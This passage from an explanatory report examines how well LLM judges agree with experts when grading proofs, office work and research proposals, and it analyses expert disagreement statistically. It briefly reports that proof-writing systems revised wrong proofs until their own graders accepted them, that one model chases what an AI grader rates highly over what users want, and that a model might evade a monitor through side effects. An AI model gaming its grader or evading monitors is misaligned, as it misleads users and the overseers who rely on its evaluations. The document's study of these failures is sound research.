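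Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. Schmitt and colleagues found that the additional graders sometimes marked a correct proof as wrong because they did not know that a theorem cited by the model existed and applied. A problem's author knows the surrounding literature and is much less likely to make this mistake. The benchmark's published grades come from the problems' authors, so they are probably more reliable than a kappa of 0.40 suggests, but each still depends on one person's reading.

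A detailed marking scheme helps experts agree. Ospanov and colleagues had two experts independently grade 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition, on its scale from 0 to 7. The experts gave identical grades in 58% of cases and were within one point in 85%. They matched exactly about as often on this eight-level scale as the research graders did on a four-level one. Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76. None of the language models tested in the same way reached 0.70, even when given the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

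Referees of research proofs have no marking scheme. For *First Proof Second Batch*, 30 specialists refereed 39 AI-written proofs. Each proof had two or three referees, who were not told which system wrote it. They rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without a second review. The editors then decided on one verdict for each proof.

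*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) later turned these reports into a test for automatic graders. It dropped one system, whose proofs each had many errors, which left 29 or 30 proofs. It then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. The referees were specialists chosen for each problem, yet they disagreed on almost half of the 29 or 30. Some of these disagreements may have been between neighbouring verdicts. A test on the 16 includes only cases that experts found clear, so it will tend to overstate a judge's accuracy.

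### Seven judges compared with 48 experts

The largest comparison of LLM judges with experts on university mathematics is *QEDBENCH*, by Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026). They took 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses in ten subjects, reworded them to make memorised solutions less useful, and had five models write a proof of each. The 48 experts had at least taken PhD-level courses and graded only problems in their own fields. They spent more than 1,000 hours on the work.

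The experts scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1. A proof with a basic logical failure got 0.25, and one with only a lapse in presentation got 0.9. A score of at least 0.9 was a pass. Two experts graded each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They were told to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever its approach.

Seven language models then graded the same proofs, of which the experts had passed 67.7%. The table shows the results for three of the models. Gonzalez and colleagues report the pass rates, the shares of wrong proofs accepted, and the share of right proofs that DeepSeek-V3 rejected. The other figures are calculated from these.

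| Judge | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Kappa with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 0.28 |

Llama 4 Maverick accepted three quarters of the proofs that the experts had failed. Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the best aligned on strictness because its pass rate was closest to the experts', but the rates are close partly because its false rejections offset some of its false acceptances. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate was further from the experts', but it agreed with them on more individual proofs. About one in six of the proofs it accepted was still wrong.

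The judges' leniency also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, the judges Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave scores that were on average 0.36 and 0.30 higher than the experts', on a scale with a maximum of 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave scores 0.14 and 0.15 lower than the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted proofs that skipped routine steps in standard calculations, whereas the judges penalised the omissions.

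Combinatorics is also one of the subjects where the models' proofs were worst. The experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations but only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics. A lenient judge inflates a model's scores by accepting wrong proofs, so it hides the model's weaknesses most in the subjects where the model does worst.

The experts' comments suggest that the judges overlooked missing assumptions and steps that did not follow. Experts took off marks for these, while the judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive layout. In one algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs (networks of points and links), models simply assumed that the graph was finite so that their argument would end. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro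 did not.

Gonzalez and colleagues tried to improve the judges by changing the rubric. The experts' rubric requires sound logic and allows steps that a specialist would find trivial. Under a second, stricter rubric, modelled on an undergraduate course, a proof loses marks for relying on an advanced theorem without deriving it. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts was 0.69 using the experts' rubric and 0.67 using the stricter one. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that more detailed instructions bring little benefit.

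The experts graded only with their own rubric, so a judge that faithfully followed the stricter one should have moved away from their scores. The correlation hardly changed, which suggests that GPT-5.2 Pro largely ignored the new instructions. A better rubric might still bring a judge closer to the experts. Newer models might also respond differently, since all seven judges had been released by the end of 2025.

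### Judges with a reference solution

The evidence is more favourable where the judge has a reference solution. Luong and colleagues built IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), half of them basic and half advanced. Their automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, the proof to grade, a reference solution and guidelines for that problem.

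Human experts and ProofAutoGrader both graded the 840 solutions by 14 public models. The models' average human and automatic grades had a correlation of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Luong and colleagues repeated the comparison on the advanced problems with 170 internal systems from their preparations for the 2025 Olympiad, and the correlation was 0.87.

On individual solutions, ProofAutoGrader most often confused "incorrect" (0 points) and "partial" (1 point), which matters little. But it sometimes missed a serious logical error or marked down a correct proof for being unconventional. Luong and colleagues relied on the experts' grades for all their main results, and they recommend using the automatic grader alongside human verification when individual grades have to be accurate.

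They also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to the advanced problems, split roughly equally among correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. Given only the problem and the solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right category for 44.3% of them, and the best of five models did so for 54.0%. Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* that ProofAutoGrader, which uses the same Gemini model with a reference solution, reached 59.4%.

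Dang and colleagues also counted ProofAutoGrader's errors, treating a grade of at least 6 out of 7 as a pass. It passed 31.7% of the solutions that the experts had failed and failed 6.2% of those they had passed. The experts had passed about 34% of the 1,000 solutions, so roughly 40% of the solutions ProofAutoGrader passed were ones the experts had failed. Its kappa with the experts works out to about 0.55. In a set with more correct proofs, a smaller share of its passes would be wrong.

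A smaller check had a much better result. For *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a panel of IMO medallists graded 50 proofs that an automatic judge had scored using a reference solution. The panel and the judge agreed on whether the proof solved the problem in 48 cases, and the other two were correct proofs that the judge had rejected. Their exact scores matched on only 30 proofs, mostly because the judge was a point or two too harsh. However, the sample contained no proofs that the judge had scored from 1 to 4, which are probably the hardest to grade.

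### Cheap judges

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) tested whether cheap models with downloadable weights could replace expensive leading models as graders. Each judge received a problem, a reference solution and a candidate proof from IMO-GradingBench, and gave a grade of 0, 1, 6 or 7. Grayzel compared the resulting pass-or-fail verdicts with those of human experts.

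The experts failed 71.5% of the 200 proofs in the main sample, so a judge that failed every proof without reading it would agree with them 71.5% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Kappa | Cost of grading 200 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail every proof | 71.5% | 0 | $0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.568 | $0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.655 | $7.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.680 | $32.45 |
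| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.664 | $0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.716 | $0.32 |

GPT-OSS-120B did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at about a hundredth of the cost. But the order of the leading judges means little. GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.5% in its best run but averaged 85.1% over four, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook it on the full set of 1,000 proofs (87.3% against 84.2%). Grayzel then tried the three cheap judges on the 435 proofs from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), which experts had also graded from 0 to 7. Gemma-4-31B did best on these, after doing worst of the three on the first benchmark.

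The rule for combining the three judges' verdicts affected which errors they made. When all three had to accept a proof, 85.5% of the accepted proofs were correct, but the judges accepted only 77.7% of the correct ones. A majority vote accepted 91.2% of the correct proofs, but only 74.4% of the proofs it accepted were correct. Agreement with the experts was similar under both rules (87.9% and 86.3%), so the choice between them depends on whether false accepts or false rejects do more harm.

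Even the unanimous rule accepted 45 proofs that the experts had failed, about one in seven of all those it accepted. The experts had graded 32 of these 4 or 5. The judges could not give those grades, so they had to round a proof with one real gap down to 1 or up to 6, which is a pass. Letting the judges use the whole scale might prevent some of these errors.

Grayzel also had a stronger model, GPT-5.5, grade 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing any earlier grades. Its grades agreed with the experts on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. Grayzel takes this as a sign that many of the disputes are not clear mistakes by the judges. That may be right, since Ospanov and colleagues' experts also differed on many grades. But only a second human grader could show how many of the original expert grades were doubtful.

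These judges all had a correct proof to compare with. Competitions supply one for every problem, but a mathematician checking a new theorem does not have one. Grayzel cites an earlier study in which cheap judges without a reference were about 10% less accurate than leading models, and does not claim that the results would carry over to new theorems.

### Why good rankings can hide wrong grades

ProofAutoGrader ranked models almost as the experts did, although it misjudged nearly a quarter of the individual solutions in IMO-GradingBench. Luong and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. The ranking used each model's average over 30 problems, which evens out errors on single proofs, and the judges on IMO-GradingBench had no reference solution or guidelines. Dang and colleagues' figures show that averaging matters even when the judge has a reference. The table applies ProofAutoGrader's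 two error rates to three invented models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are right | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Proofs that the judge passes | 44% | 57% | 69% |
| Share of passed proofs that are wrong | 57% | 34% | 18% |

The judge ranks the models correctly, but most of the model A proofs it passes are incorrect. It also shrinks a true gap of 20 points between models to about 12. On 30 problems, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points, so even the ranking is uncertain when two models are close.

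As with the judges of Lean statements, the ranking of models is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Averaging several grades of the same proof helps when the errors are random. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), one run of a small judge correlated at 0.563 with the human grades of 90 proofs, and the average of five runs correlated at 0.726. Combining it with two other judges raised the correlation to about 0.8. But averaging cannot remove an error that the judges share, such as accepting a false "well-known result".

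Shared errors do the most damage when a system writes proofs to satisfy a grader. Many systems have one model write a proof and another grade it, then revise the proof until the grader accepts it. Like the Lean agent that kept editing until its translation compiled, such a system can end up with errors that its check doesn't catch. Dang and colleagues call this a cognitive well. They describe a 2025 system that produced proofs for 28 of the 30 advanced IMO-ProofBench problems. Its own grader gave each proof full marks five times in a row, but most were completely wrong. When Dang and colleagues ran the system themselves, its grader accepted a solution that stated outright that the final step was unproved. They attribute this kind of failure to a loophole in the grader's instructions.

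Dang and colleagues' own system uses a much stricter grader. It accepts 17.2% of wrong proofs, compared with ProofAutoGrader's 31.7%, but rejects 26.1% of right ones and chooses the correct category only 28.1% of the time. The system solved fewer problems with a version that matched the experts' grades far more often (49.8%). A false accept ends the search with a wrong proof, while a false reject only leads to another round of work. They also argue that a grader's partial marks are not very trustworthy, because judging how serious a gap is requires knowing how to fill it.

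*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 points out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. The official graders gave full marks to its proofs of four problems but one point each to its proofs of the other two, although both the system's own graders and a separate jury of models had given those two proofs credit.

First Proof's organisers have begun penalising wrong proofs. Their third batch of research problems, in October 2026, again had two or three referees for each submission. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1 and that an unanswered problem scored 0, so a bad proof could score lower than no proof. The best system, ProofCouncil, had nine of its ten proofs accepted as correct, and GPT-6 Astra had seven. Another system submitted nothing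 for five of the ten problems, although Schmitt and colleagues had found that models almost never leave a problem unanswered.

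## Workplace documents and research proposals

A budget, a slide deck or a research plan can be good in some ways and bad in others, unlike a proof, which is either right or wrong. Two skilled professionals would also produce different files from the same request. Software can confirm that a file opens and has the right format, but there is no gold reference for its contents, so evaluators usually ask an expert to choose the better of two pieces of work.

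### Comparing models with professionals

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to office work. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and software developers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer.

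Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished work. Other experts reviewed each task five times on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and used these for its main results. Each of these takes a professional an average of 404 minutes, or nearly seven hours.

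A grader from the same occupation as the professional received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and ranked the work. The professional's work was ranked alongside the models' work rather than used as a reference answer, so a model could win with something that looked nothing like it. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 verdicts per model.

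The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these traits in to avoid altering the work.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 won 39.0%. Both models date from 2025 and are now several generations old, so the method matters more here than the scores.

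### Why the models lost

Graders had to justify their choices, and Patwardhan and colleagues used an automatic procedure to sort the justifications by main reason. Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they did not follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 followed instructions best and made few factual or calculation errors, but lost mainly because of formatting.

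GPT-5's formatting was bad enough to explain this. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had glaring faults. A PowerPoint file with text running off a slide is still valid, so a format check would not catch the fault. Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of faulty PowerPoint files fell to 64%, and the model's win rate in the comparisons rose by five percentage points.

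Work that lost a comparison could still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review a sample of GPT-5's losses. These experts rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning that using the work would do real harm, such as giving a patient the wrong diagnosis, and about another 26% bad. In about 23% of cases they disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work. They considered the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

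By this count, about seven in ten of the losing pieces were usable. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 18% of its work both lost and was unfit for use. A manager deciding whether to rely on the model would care more about that 18% than about how often it lost.

### Whether review costs more than it saves

Judging a model's work took an expert 109 minutes on average, which costs $86 at the median wage for the occupation. The 1,980 verdicts for one model could therefore cost up to $170,000. The real cost was probably lower, because the 109-minute average covers only the first time a grader saw each task, and graders could rank several pieces of work together.

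Review also takes up much of the time that a model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets a model try a task, reviews the result and does the task over again if it is not good enough. The expected time is:

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and the professional took 404, so GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast. Including 109 minutes of review and a 61% chance that the professional had to redo the task, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, the professional would have finished sooner without the model.

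The formula assumes that the professional throws away every piece that would have lost the comparison. The second group of experts found most of those pieces acceptable, so the formula probably understates the saving. But it also leaves out the cost of any catastrophic error that the reviewer misses.

### The automated grader

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5 that compares two pieces of work, as the experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the professional and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so it is half when one verdict is a tie and the other a win. Agreement was 65.7% between the grader and the experts, and 70.8% among the experts.

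These figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not assess reliably. It had no internet access, could run only Python, lacked some fonts and had trouble with sounds other than speech.

The five-point gap looks small, but neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha suit their data less well because the verdicts are ordered scores, although alpha can handle such scores. The baseline to beat is again a grader that doesn't examine the outputs, here one that always chooses the professional's work. The table gives this baseline's rough agreement with the experts, ignoring ties.

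| Model | Comparisons won | Agreement if the grader always chose the professional |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Average | 32.7% | 67.3% |

On these five models, a grader that always chose the professional's work without looking would agree with the experts about as often as OpenAI's automated grader did. Such a grader could not rank the models at all, so the comparison doesn't prove that the automated grader is useless. The comparison is also approximate, because it leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and because the published averages may weight the models differently. But the automated grader's 66% agreement with the experts is weak evidence that it can tell good work from bad.

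Agreement was highest on the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute this to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's. That is surely part of the reason, but the table shows that chance agreement is also highest for those models.

The grader, which was built from GPT-5, agreed less with the experts about the work of capable OpenAI models. When it judged models from other companies, it came closest to agreeing with the experts as often as they agreed with each other. The strongest model in the study was Claude, so the difficulty of grading strong work does not fully explain the gap. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that language models favour their own responses. That is a plausible explanation, but lower agreement doesn't show whether the grader's errors favoured OpenAI models. Comparing the grader's win rate for each model with the experts'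 would show this.

The direction matters because later uses of the benchmark, such as GDPval-AA, have replaced the experts with LLM judges, and a judge's preference for one company's style would distort the ranking of models. Agreement figures for one grader on 2025 models cannot rule out such a preference in another judge grading newer models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider their grader a full substitute.

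Models may also learn to please such judges. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but the same thing happened when proof-writing systems revised wrong proofs until their own graders accepted them.

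People who need the work can judge it against their own standards, which is a stricter test than comparing outputs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small employer with its own standards, but a model can evidently lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what a particular employer needs.

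### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are harder for experts to judge than finished reports or spreadsheets, because a proposal's value depends on the results of experiments that nobody has run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm. One of the proposals is to study whether a model that has worked inside a monitoring system could use side effects such as delays to learn how to evade it.

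Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals by professional researchers and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have prompted each one. The final set had 45 questions, and the model wrote three new proposals for each. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher). Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. They also rated their own confidence.

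At first, the researchers hardly agreed. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of researchers in the other pair. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and confidence filtering for raising agreement from 53% to 68%. Without the confidence filter, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among confident researchers it rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be due to chance because it rests on only about 60 comparisons. Agreement was higher when a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, at 83% on 18 comparisons within a question and 79% on a larger set that spanned different questions.

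The benchmark therefore keeps only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. Limiting how often any proposal could appear reduced these from 166 pairs to 92.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the researcher who set its label. The preferences based on these scores matched the labels 77% of the time. If they had applied the limit by removing pairs at random, the figure could have been between 70% and 82%.

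Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, including one who supplied 38, and four supplied none. A model's agreement with the labels therefore mostly measures its agreement with those three.

### How models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would be expected to score about 60%. The top score is therefore not convincing evidence of skill.

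Other results suggest that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, and from 46% to 58% in a harder format where it scored one proposal at a time. It also chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, according to the post announcing *TASTE*. These figures imply that it got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

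In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models were both told to judge the idea itself and ignore how well a proposal answered the question. But the models' explanations relied on the question 42% of the time for these pairs, compared with 5% for the rest. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points.

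A model can score below chance by consistently favouring something that the experts disregard. This may be relevant to Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With only 92 pairs, the differences among these scores mean little. But although the newer models are much stronger at most other tasks, they have not come closer to these labels.

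The way Baig and colleagues selected the proposals may also have made the test harder for models. Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 80 proposals for each question, and automatic graders and an AI agent narrowed them to three, with some human guidance. This filtering probably removed the proposals that a language model could easily recognise as poor, leaving the differences that models are worst at detecting.

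Readers of the announcement raised other objections. One calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had no web search. Another pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgements. A co-author of the paper replied that a reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time well without a staged discussion, but accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after discussion.

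### What a label means when the outcome is unknown

Each label in TASTE records which of two proposals a confident researcher preferred. Nobody carried out either proposal, so it is unknown which would have led to better research. The 77% measures the researchers' consistency rather than their accuracy. If all ten shared a mistaken belief about which techniques work, a model would score higher by choosing proposals that fit that belief.

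Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons for disagreement in transcripts of the discussions. In about a third of cases, someone misread the proposal, found it confusing or did not know of earlier work, all problems that discussion can fix. In 23%, the researchers expected different results, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. They could settle these disagreements only by running the experiment. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease, or combined them differently. No experiment would settle that, and a single correct label may not exist.

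The labels could still be useful for training a model to predict experts' preferences. If it predicted them well, it could take over some of the feedback that researchers now give one another, which is the use Baig and colleagues had in mind. Using the same labels to train a model to choose research directions would be riskier, because the model would learn the researchers' mistakes along with their knowledge.

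Other benchmarks use later outcomes instead of experts' preferences. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how quickly they gathered citations, which requires no experts but partly measures popularity. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method would count a good idea that nobody pursued as a miss.

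*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores a model's experiment designs by their results. The model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem in AI development, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match a human expert. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts on eight tasks, though the uncertainty is wide (a reduction by a factor of 1.15 to 4.37).

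This is consistent with the poor scores on TASTE, because Sherburn's models did not have to decide which problem was worth studying. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. Researchers can find out within days whether a design works, but may not know for years whether the question was worth asking.

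## The cost of expert labels and how to combine them with automatic scores

Expert verdicts in GDPval cost about $86 each, and few evaluators can pay for thousands at that price. Many instead use an LLM judge to score every output and have experts label a small sample. They can then use the expert labels to test the judge, improve it or correct its average score.

### The price of a judgement

Researchers calculate the cost of a judgement in different ways. GDPval's $86 is the pay for 109 minutes at the median wage of the grader's occupation. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses reviewers' salaries and time to estimate the cost of reviewing a proposal to use a research facility's instruments. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) assumes that three crowdworkers, paid $12 an hour, each spend a minute checking a model's explanation.

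For LLM judges, Grayzel reports what a hosting service charged in May 2026 to grade competition proofs. *Autorubric* (2026) and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) give the cost of checking an answer against one rubric criterion.

| What is judged | Who judges | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace documents | A professional | $86 |
| A research proposal | A scientist | $54.90 |
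| Which of two proposals is better | An LLM judge | $0.0046 |
| A model's explanation | Three crowdworkers | $0.60 |
| A model's explanation | GPT-6 Astra | $0.017 |
| A competition proof | Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.162 |
| A competition proof | GPT-OSS-120B | $0.0016 |
| A long research report, one criterion | Two LLM judges (average) | $0.023 |
| An answer, one criterion | Three LLM judges | $0.0004 to $0.0041 |

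Scientists cost 823 times as much as a model for ranking 30 research proposals, and 346 times as much for ranking 70. The ratio appears to be 12,000 in the rows for research proposals because they give the cost of a single judgement. A scientist scores each proposal once, but the model has to compare every pair, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 proposals.

Scarce specialists cost far more than the table suggests. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists, and a 109-minute judgement at that rate would cost about $900. An LLM judge's price depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. In *Autorubric*, the system with the longest reports was the most expensive to evaluate. Paying for more reasoning doesn't always improve agreement with experts. Grayzel spent four times as much to run Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting, and agreement stayed at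 84.0%.

### One-off and recurring costs

A benchmark's makers pay for its questions, reference answers and tests up front, but they may have to pay again for later checks. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) paid 38 experts a total of $48,700 to annotate and clean its questions, which can test any number of models. Scale AI's engineers later spent 404 hours checking reported faults in SWE-Bench Pro.

Expert grading is a recurring cost because each new model produces outputs that nobody has judged. QEDBENCH's experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading proofs by five models, so grading a sixth would take roughly another 200. An LLM judge also costs money each time it runs, and a system that revises its work until a judge accepts it must run the judge at every round.

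The cost of checking the judge depends on whether the judge or the model being tested has changed. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that evaluators can check a new judge on outputs that experts have already labelled. Testing a new model generally requires new expert labels, because the judge may make different mistakes on that model's outputs.

These labels usually take up most of the budget. At GDPval's price, 200 expert labels for one model cost $17,200, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 could judge 2,000 outputs for $324 at the price Grayzel paid per proof.

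### How expert disagreement limits what can be measured

Even an unlimited supply of labels from single experts would leave some uncertainty about a judge, because the experts make mistakes. Suppose two experts answer a yes/no question, each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)²:

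agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.71 gives a ≈ 0.82, so a perfect judge would match a single expert only 82% of the time. An evaluator who saw that figure might conclude that the judge was wrong on nearly a fifth of the outputs.

Taking the majority verdict of three experts raises the limit, because the majority is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a). The table applies both formulas to agreement rates from earlier sections.

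| What two experts judged | How often they agreed | Perfect judge's match with one expert | Perfect judge's match with a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a research proof has faulty logic | 66.7% | 79% | 89% |
| Which workplace document is better | 71% | 82% | 92% |
| Whether a database question or its gold query is wrong | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| Whether a research proof has the correct end result | 93.7% | 97% | over 99% |

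The formula can also estimate an imperfect judge's accuracy. If the judge is right with probability b and an expert with probability a, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). GDPval's automated grader matched the experts 66% of the time, which gives b ≈ 0.75, seven points below the experts' implied accuracy.

These are rough estimates because the assumptions rarely hold exactly. GDPval allowed ties, so its verdicts were not strictly yes or no. Experts may also differ in skill. An expert who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 73% of the time would also agree on 71% of outputs, but a perfect judge would agree with the first much more often than with the second.

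The formula overestimates experts' accuracy when some outputs are harder to judge than others. Suppose experts are always right on 40% of the outputs and right only 59% of the time on the rest. They would still agree 71% of the time, but their overall accuracy would be 75%, not the 82% that the formula gives. Shared mistakes, such as those that BIRD's annotators made by trusting a wrong column description, have the same effect.

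The formula also counts chance agreement as accuracy, so it would give an accuracy of 0.90 for two careless raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random. Its result is meaningless where there is no right answer, as in some of the disputes over research proposals.

An LLM judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other by making the same mistakes as they do. *PRBench* (2025) had two experts and several LLM judges check model responses to 101 professional tasks against a rubric. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, while the average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.603 for o4-mini. If the judges' errors were independent of the experts', the judges would be slightly more accurate than the experts. But the judges may just as well have shared some of the experts' misreadings, and we can't tell from these labels which explanation is right.

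### When a judge only seems to match people

Researchers often measure how often a judge agrees with the majority verdict, then compare that with how often individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a majority is more reliable than any one of its members. If experts are right 82% of the time and a judge only 75%, the judge will match a majority of three experts on 71% of outputs, about as often as two experts match each other.

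*Beyond correlation* measured a similar effect in 2024. In one of its datasets, five people labelled each of about 10,000 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and the study used its most common answer. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the people and between the model and the people's majority label.

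| Pairs of sentences | Share of the dataset | Agreement among people | Model's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset, the model appears slightly better than the people, but its advantage comes entirely from the pairs they disagreed about. When all five people agreed, and so were most likely to be right, the model contradicted them 11% of the time. *Beyond correlation* recommends reporting results separately for clear and disputed cases.

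The comparison with 1.00 exaggerates the gap, though. That figure was guaranteed, because the group contains only pairs on which the five people agreed. A sixth person would presumably have disagreed with them occasionally, so a fairer comparison would be with someone whose labels were not used to form the group.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a test that compares an LLM judge with human annotators. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees better with the remaining people.

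Suppose three experts mark a query as pass, pass and fail, and the judge passes it. When the test leaves out the third expert, the judge matches both of the others and the third expert matches neither, so the judge does better. When it leaves out the first expert, the judge and that expert each match one of the remaining two, so they tie, and the test counts the tie in favour of both.

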